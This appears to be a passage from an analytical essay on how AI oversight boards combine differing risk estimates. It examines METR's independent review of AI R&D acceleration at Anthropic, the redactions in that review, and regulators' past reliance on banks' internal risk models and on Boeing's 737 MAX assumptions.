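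In the example, a reassuring test would move the member's range from 35–65% to about 45–74%, and a worrying one to about 26–55%. Both ranges include 50%, so she prefers the coin flip in either case. If everyone else abstains, she has no reason to vote, and the same is true for each of the others. The board then decides by coin flip and is right only half the time, however many tests its members have run.

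Such a collapse is possible but not inevitable. The same board may also have an equilibrium in which members' votes reveal what they know, provided they stick to the plan that seemed best before they saw their results. Matthew Ryan has found conditions under which ambiguity helps juries that must be unanimous use information better. Unlike the voters in these models, board members can also show each other their evidence. Five reassuring tests together would move the range to about 80–93%, at which point no member would want to toss a coin.

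The argument also depends on what happens in a tie. If the board holds the model back in a tie, abstaining offers no protection and has the same effect as voting to hold it back. If the chair has a casting vote, abstaining leaves the decision to the chair.

The menu matters as well. Like the blends of policies considered earlier, a coin toss helps only when each policy does well where the other does badly. Suppose the board has to choose between safeguards and the defences against similar models. The academic's worst case is then −0.5 for safeguards and −0.18 for the defences, but 2.65 for a coin toss between them. If the other members were tied, the academic would abstain. The developer, whose range is narrow, would vote for safeguards, which are worth at least 5.22 throughout that range. (If safeguards were one vote ahead, the academic would vote for the defences in order to produce the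 tie.)

Members can have reason to abstain even if they are not averse to ambiguity. In a 1996 model by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, voters who know little abstain so that those who know more can decide. In a large electorate whose members all want the same thing, this does no harm because the right candidate still almost always wins. On an AI oversight board, the member who knows most about the model is likely to be the developer, and its aims may differ from everyone else's. If the other members abstained out of respect for its expertise, the developer's belief would decide the outcome without any selection rule.

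## How AI oversight bodies are composed and informed

None of the main AI oversight bodies has both the example board's mix of members and its power over releases. The table compares seven real or proposed arrangements with the rules discussed so far.

| Body | Who sits on it | Do developers? | What it can decide | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent | No executives since September 2024 | Whether to delay or halt a release | Worst case, because management and the committee must both consent |
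| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic | No | Who joins Anthropic's board | None |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | No | Whether to send the European Commission an alert | Worst case, but only as advice |
| EU advisory forum | Industry, civil society, academia and EU agencies | Industry does | Nothing (it advises) | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Their employees may | Nothing (it reports) | None |
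| Auditors under the White House accord | Evaluators that each developer hires | No | Nothing by default | One account |
| Proposed verification organisations | Private certifiers approved by a government | Depends on the proposal | Whether to certify a model | Selection rule, with the developer selecting |

### Committees and trusts inside the companies

OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Under the terms OpenAI announced that month in *An update on our safety & security practices*, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and the committee and the full board can delay a release. Delaware's attorney general strengthened these terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.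 The committee can now halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair may not sit on the board of the for-profit company.

OpenAI therefore releases a model only if management and the committee both accept it. Suppose both had the same aims as the example board, but management put the probability of harm at 1% and the committee put it at 30%. The committee would hold the model back, as the worst-case rule would. But OpenAI has not published a voting rule for the committee or explained how the committee estimates risk from a briefing. To reach 30%, the committee would have to interpret the evaluations management presented very differently from how management did.

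Anthropic's Trust is further removed from decisions about individual releases. Anthropic described it in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as five people with no financial stake in the company who would eventually elect a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trustees influence who judges the risk, but nothing published shows how they assess that risk, so none of the rules for combining beliefs describes them.

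The trustees can also ask for outside evidence. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and its August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

### Panels that advise governments

The EU's AI Act sets up two advisory bodies. One, the scientific panel, consists of experts selected by the European Commission. Article 68 requires them to be independent of all AI model providers, and each must publish a declaration of interests. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete EU-wide risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". There is no matching procedure for reporting that a model is safer than the Commission thought, so alerts can only push towards caution. But the Commission doesn't have to act on them, and the Act gives no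 formula for weighing an alert against the provider's own assessment. The Act leaves the panel's procedure for issuing alerts to a separate regulation.

The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, whereas most other outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. The Commission can also test a model itself, through its programming interface or source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

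The *advisory forum* looks more like the example board. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and reserves places for industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The forum elects two chairs and writes its own rules of procedure. It can advise the Commission and the board of national representatives, but it has no say over releases. A developer on the forum could at most persuade the people who decide on releases.

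The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so two members could work for the same company. The panel summarises existing research in an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Its founding resolution doesn't require the members to agree on a probability of harm. The panel can therefore report a disagreement without resolving it, unlike a board that has to decide on a release.

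### Auditors that developers choose

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, leading AI companies, including Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor's report gives the public a second account of the risk, but the developer chooses the auditor, and a single auditor has no one else's estimate to combine with its own.

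That last point matters more in proposals for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that a government would approve to certify AI models. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate such organisations and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that could choose among several organisations would have reason to pick the one with the lowest estimate of the risk. This is the selection rule again, except that the developer would apply it instead of the planner. As a safeguard, the bill would have let the attorney general withdraw a designation if an organisation lost its independence from the industry.

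Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley. METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented case so far of an outsider forming its own belief from a developer's evidence.

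### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. This matters for safety because an AI that speeds up the development of its successors could leave people less time to find and fix problems.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR that also lists metrics from several stages of training, the computing power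 used at each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR saw more than it had expected to, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from Anthropic's records of their performance. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

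On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. A ban on owning shares does not remove this form of dependence.

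### METR's estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. In the terms used for the example board, METR's reference belief is 2 and its belief set runs at least from 1.3 to 3. The team was not unanimous, so "METR's estimate" is a majority view.

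The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this is as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

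The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

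METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight because people can set up experiments much faster without the company producing better models at nearly the same rate.

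None of these figures is a probability of harm. A board could accept that progress had doubled in speed and still disagree about how dangerous that was. Success on tasks that a computer can grade also may not carry over to messier work. But the assessment shows that an outsider who studies a developer's private data can end up more worried than one who sees only public information. Mowshowitz points out that the publicly released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

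### The public and private versions of the August risk report

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statements. The company's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and requires the automation of research to be a plausible cause.

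The public version of the August risk report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

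The public statement could mislead a board even if every word were true, because it gave Anthropic's reference belief but left out a belief set that extended past the threshold. A board that judged by the best estimate would conclude that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, while a board that followed the worst-case rule and had seen the private version would have to allow for the possibility that Anthropic had crossed it.

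In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The two organisations had largely the same evidence and rated the overall risk the same, so they disagreed mainly about how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

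By November the gap had narrowed. Cotra judged from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material. In a share-offering filing that same week, Cotra notes, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

An outsider can sometimes dispute a developer's case without seeing all the data. METR (2026) concluded that the section on risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, a survey of staff about their use of AI had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration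 well before AI could do all the research. An academic on an oversight board could have raised these objections without access to internal data, because they concern the reasoning. It is harder for an outsider to produce a better estimate, because the February report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

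### What Anthropic redacted

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers know that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report lists what METR could and could not discuss. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

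METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would hold back further acceleration. This is perhaps its most worrying finding, because without a bottleneck each generation of models could speed up the next. Readers cannot check the analysis behind it, which is a serious loss for anyone trying to judge the risk. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

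Not every assessment involves redactions on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the four companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since knowing how a company speeds up its research is far more useful to a competitor than knowing how it monitors its agents.

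### Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave a second reason, that some safety information could help malicious actors.

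The first reason is partly a safety argument. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would add to the danger. But a company that cared only about its competitive position would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which motive counted for more.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December (White, 2026). She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and repeated that the missing information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

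Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee of Parliament. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one and also applies to an oversight board. The danger of helping competitors is a strong reason not to publish evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few people bound to secrecy. Some danger remains, because every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and an academic on the board might later work for another developer. Rules on confidentiality and future employment could reduce that risk. Without them, a developer could reasonably show its evidence to METR and refuse it to the rest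 of the board.

Access that depends on consent can also end. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. White's letter describes the company's work with the UK's AI Security Institute as an important collaboration that it wants to continue, but a collaboration gives the institute no right to test the next model. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would replace consent with a legal duty, as the European Commission's information powers already do.

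### Influence without a seat

A developer that controls what evidence a board sees can affect its decision without being a member. Suppose the example board consists only of the evaluator, the academic and the civil-society group, who estimate the probability that the model is harmful at 5%, 10% and 30%. Given the original options, they vote 2 to 1 for safeguards over holding the model back. Now suppose the developer has run a test and got an alarming result that was seven times as likely if the model is harmful as if it is safe. If the board saw this result, Bayes' rule would raise the three estimates to about 27%, 44% and 75%, and all three members would vote to hold the model back.

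| Member | Without the result | With the result |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | 5% (safeguards) | 27% (hold) |
| Academic | 10% (safeguards) | 44% (hold) |
| Civil-society group | 30% (hold) | 75% (hold) |

By withholding the result, the developer gets its model released with safeguards. An average, a median or the selection rule would give the same two decisions as the vote. Only a rule that followed the most worried member, such as the worst-case rule, would hold the model back whether or not the developer shared the result. The three members could disagree with the developer and with each other, and still all be wrong in a way that favors the developer.

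If the developer would publish every reassuring result, the board should treat a missing result as an alarming one. Silence is weaker evidence of harm if the developer may also withhold reassuring results to protect commercial secrets. Suppose the test gives an alarming result 70% of the time if the model is harmful and 10% of the time if it is safe, and the developer withholds all alarming results and half of the reassuring ones. The developer would then be silent 85% of the time if the model is harmful and 55% of the time if it is safe, a ratio of only about one and a half. After silence, the evaluator's estimate would rise from 5% to about 7.5%, the academic's to 15% and the group's to 40%, and the board would still require safeguards.

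METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly solves this problem. An evaluator who has seen the result can tell the board that it is alarming, and that the developer has redacted the details, without revealing a trade secret. This is much better than silence, and it made public a finding that Anthropic's own report had understated. However, the board has to trust one evaluator's reading of the evidence, and in METR's case that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The academic and the civil-society group could discount METR's conclusion, but they could not replace it with a better-founded one.

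Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Auditors usually check claims against an agreed method, but no method has yet been agreed for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, or for telling whether training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment tests. More outside experts therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it. A board could partly meet this need by giving two or more evaluators the same confidential access and asking each for an estimate before they confer. If their estimates differed, the board would learn how much depended on judgement, and it would have more than one informed belief to combine with the developer's.

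## When regulators relied on a company's own risk model

A board can end up with the developer's belief without applying any rule for combining beliefs, simply because it has no other belief to use. Suppose the evaluator, the academic and the civil-society group have seen too little of a new AI model to estimate its risk, and the developer puts the probability of harm at 1%. The average, median, lowest and highest of the available estimates are then all 1%. The board would allow release under averaging, the worst-case rule or minimax regret, unless it feared misspecification enough to require safeguards anyway. The other members could say that any probability is possible, but a rule that requires a shared belief would still favor the developer's confident estimate over their wide range.

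For decades, bank and aircraft regulators have sometimes relied on a company's own view of the risk. Loan records and crash investigations show what happened when they did.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, required the same capital for every corporate loan, however risky. Riskier loans paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer them. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital they needed if supervisors approved the models.

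The calculation for an unsecured loan is

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

Under the standard approach, nearly every German company has a risk weight of 100%, so a €100 loan requires €8 of capital. Under the internal approach, the risk weight depends on the bank's own estimate of how likely the borrower is to default within a year. A formula converts this estimate into the losses expected in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, and the bank needs enough capital to cover the part of those losses above the average. In the simpler version of the internal approach, regulators fix all the other inputs.

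The €100 loan requires €5.19 of capital at a default probability of 0.38% and €6.09 at 0.54%. The requirement rises fastest where the probability is lowest, so a small cut to the estimate saves a bank the most capital when the estimate is already low.

### German banks and the loans that counted

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks, out of 1,603, that adopted the internal approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the internal approach and others still under the standard one. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for loans under the internal approach affected its capital requirement.

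| Average, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them elsewhere. The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. All the banks were predicting the same event, because a firm that defaults on one loan usually counts as having defaulted on all of them. The estimates were still 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements.

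The error was largest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, but 0.53% did. Banks had to hold €1.90 of capital for every €100 of these loans, while the actual default rate implied €6.10. Using actual default rates for all loans under the internal approach would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

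The banks charged higher interest on the loans they described as safer, which suggests that they knew more than they reported. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks. But Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing loan moved to the internal approach, its estimated default probability did not change significantly. The gap came mainly from loans made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers left out unfavourable impressions of borrowers, which supervisors could not check.

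Another possible cause doesn't involve dishonesty. If several banks compete to lend to a firm, the bank with the lowest estimate of the firm's risk can offer the best terms and will tend to win the loan. Only that bank's estimate then enters the records. Competition would thus select the lowest estimate, much as the selection rule does on the example board's original menu. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but think the interest rates show that it can't be the whole explanation.

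The supervisors approved every model, required at least three years of prior use and made banks validate their models annually. But they had to examine hundreds of models one at a time, and they did not see the interest rates. The bias became clear only when researchers compared the records of all 45 banks.

### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares these estimates across 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, it measures how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it.

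Banks with less capital estimated lower default probabilities, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in their main capital ratio. Over whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan, and so the capital it requires, by about a third.

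Plosser and Santos also found the pattern when they compared the same bank at different times. A permanent difference in attitude, with poorly capitalised banks being more relaxed about risk and honestly giving low estimates, can't explain that. The pattern was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of poorly capitalised banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that they left out information the banks had.

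This study compares banks with each other and not with later defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. The German study fills that gap. Some of the disagreement is probably honest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace it to banks' differing models and private information as well as their incentives. They also find that loans on which banks disagree more carry higher interest rates, even after controlling for loan and borrower risk. Lenders seem to charge for the disagreement itself, as the actuaries did when experts contradicted each other.

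A regulator without its own model can notice bias by comparing companies' risk estimates with each other. But Plosser and Santos warn that a bank expecting this may report what it thinks the other banks will report. An AI oversight board would need several evaluators to make similar comparisons, because a new AI model usually has only one developer.

### What the later Basel rules changed

In 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes these agreements, limited how far banks could rely on their own risk models. It gave more detailed instructions for estimating risk and raised the lowest default probability a bank may use for a corporate loan to 0.05%. It also set an *output floor*, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025.

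The minimum probability would have done little about the worst error in Germany, because the average estimate for the safest-looking quarter of loans was 0.06%, already above the new minimum. The output floor is stronger. If it applied to a single unsecured loan of €100, it would require €5.80 of capital (72.5% of €8), close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank can still hold too little capital against one group of loans if its other loans have high risk weights.

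The floor works even though the regulator doesn't know the true probability of default. An AI oversight board could do the same by setting minimum safeguards that no developer's estimate could remove. The board would then sometimes restrict a model that was as safe as its developer believed. The same drawback led regulators to abandon the flat charges of Basel I.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bank supervisors could at least see the estimates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relied on an assumption about the 737 MAX that it hardly examined.

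The aircraft's new engines tended to lift its nose in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how false readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

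Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Boeing assumed they would take four seconds, one to notice the fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees in that time, which pilots should have been able to overcome. On the Lion Air flight, the first movement lasted 10 seconds and more than 20 others followed.

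Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react to a fault used a four-second figure from FAA guidance, which told test pilots to wait that long before correcting a fault they knew was coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concludes that manufacturers seem to have used the figure to predict how airline pilots would react to a fault they did not expect. The panel found no studies to support it. Three of the four seconds dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they knew a problem was coming.

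The regulator and the company therefore shared a wrong belief. If the FAA had made its own estimate from its own guidance, it would have agreed with Boeing, and a board that averaged the two estimates would have been no safer. The error was misspecification, which evidence from outside both organisations could have revealed.

Realistic tests might have done so too. Boeing tested the failure in a simulator but reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The test left out the sensor failure that caused this movement, and therefore also the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the crews faced at the same time. On both accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots' responses differed from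 one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air aircraft survived that previous flight because a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which was responsible for judging manufacturers' assumptions about flight crews, could have challenged the assumption. But different parts of the agency received only fragments of information about MCAS, and a description of it disappeared from the draft manual for crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about it. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly came under undue pressure, and its own office had too few specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA could not independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS.

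Both sets of reviewers wanted the assumption replaced with evidence. The panel recommended basing reaction times on scientific studies, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alarm a failure might set off. But a regulator that runs its own tests is still not independent if the company can influence them. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that during the aircraft's recertification, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

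### A regulator with its own model

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has made itself more independent of banks' own risk models. In its annual stress tests, it uses its own models, with detailed data from the banks on their loans and other holdings, to project how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Since 2020, the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio has helped set an extra capital requirement for that bank, of at least 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank can't reduce the projected losses by adopting a more optimistic model of its own.

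For years the Fed did not publish its models in full, partly to stop banks from arranging their holdings to suit the models. Banks complained that they could neither predict nor contest requirements that changed sharply from year to year, and in December 2024 banking groups sued. In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October 2025, it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Fed governor Michael Barr opposed the October proposal, arguing that it would weaken the tests. In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave the existing extra requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments.

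Anthropic's redactions from METR's report made the company's risk harder to check, whereas the Fed's secrecy about its model made the regulator's reasoning harder to check but also harder to exploit. Behn and colleagues doubt that a supervisor's own models would solve the problem they found, because banks change their behaviour once they know the rules. This is a good reason to expect trouble if the supervisor publishes its model, but relying on a bank's own model is still weaker. A bank that knows the Fed's model can buy assets whose risk the model underrates, while a bank that supplies the model can also understate the risk of the assets it already has.

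The Fed's approach has its own drawback, since a mistake in the Fed's model affects every bank at once. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI, except for harms such as cybercrime, where a government evaluator could fit a model to past losses as the Fed does.

### What company models do better

The case for relying on companies is stronger than these failures suggest. Banks know their borrowers, and manufacturers their aircraft, better than regulators do. Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and a regulator would need an enormous staff to reproduce them all. The European Central Bank needed about 100 people just to review banks' models, in a programme of more than 200 on-site examinations that began in 2017.

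Aviation regulators have also long used delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate to gain expertise, and that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. When the panel reported, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

In the German data, the models that set capital were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though they put the overall probability of default too low. A regulator could therefore use a bank's model to rank loans by risk and use actual defaults to set the overall probability. This would keep the detail an outsider can't match while removing much of the bank's influence over the overall estimate.

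An AI oversight board could use part of this idea. A developer is probably well placed to judge which of its models, or which uses of a model, are most dangerous. The board could accept that ranking and still set the overall probability from other evidence. For the most serious harms, however, the board would have no equivalent of a default rate to use in correcting the developer's figure.

Another remedy is to penalise optimistic reports. Plosser and Santos note that banks faced no specified penalty when their models performed poorly, and they cite work by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showing that people report honestly only if the expected punishment for not doing so exceeds what they would lose by reporting. For bank loans, a regulator could base the penalty on later defaults. But if an AI developer reports a 1% risk of catastrophe and the true risk is 10%, there will still usually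 be no catastrophe, so a board would have to penalise the developer for withholding evidence instead.

### Lack of information and the rule for combining beliefs

A board that adopts the developer's belief because it lacks information needs a different remedy from one that adopts it because of the selection rule. Suppose the evaluator gets access to the AI model, runs its own tests and estimates a 10% probability of harm. The table compares a board that averages the available estimates with one that applies the selection rule to the original menu. Neither board fears misspecification.

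| Estimates available | Board that averages | Board that uses the selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's 1% only | 1%, release | 1%, release |
| Developer's 1% and evaluator's 10% | 5.5%, release with safeguards | 1%, release |

The evaluator's new estimate changes the averaging board's decision but not the selection-rule board's, so paying for more tests would not make that second board more careful.

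Changing the rule for combining estimates also doesn't help a board that has only one, as the first row shows. The FAA had a single estimate of pilots' reaction time, four seconds, so any formula would have produced the same answer.

The two causes can occur together. German supervisors lacked the comparisons that would have exposed the banks' bias, and the Basel formula gave full weight to a bank's approved estimate and did not include any other. Better data would not have changed the required capital unless supervisors forced the bank to revise its model. To find out which problem a board has, an outsider could ask what it would do with a well-supported risk estimate higher than the developer's. If the board has no procedure that lets such an estimate change its decision, more evidence will not be enough.
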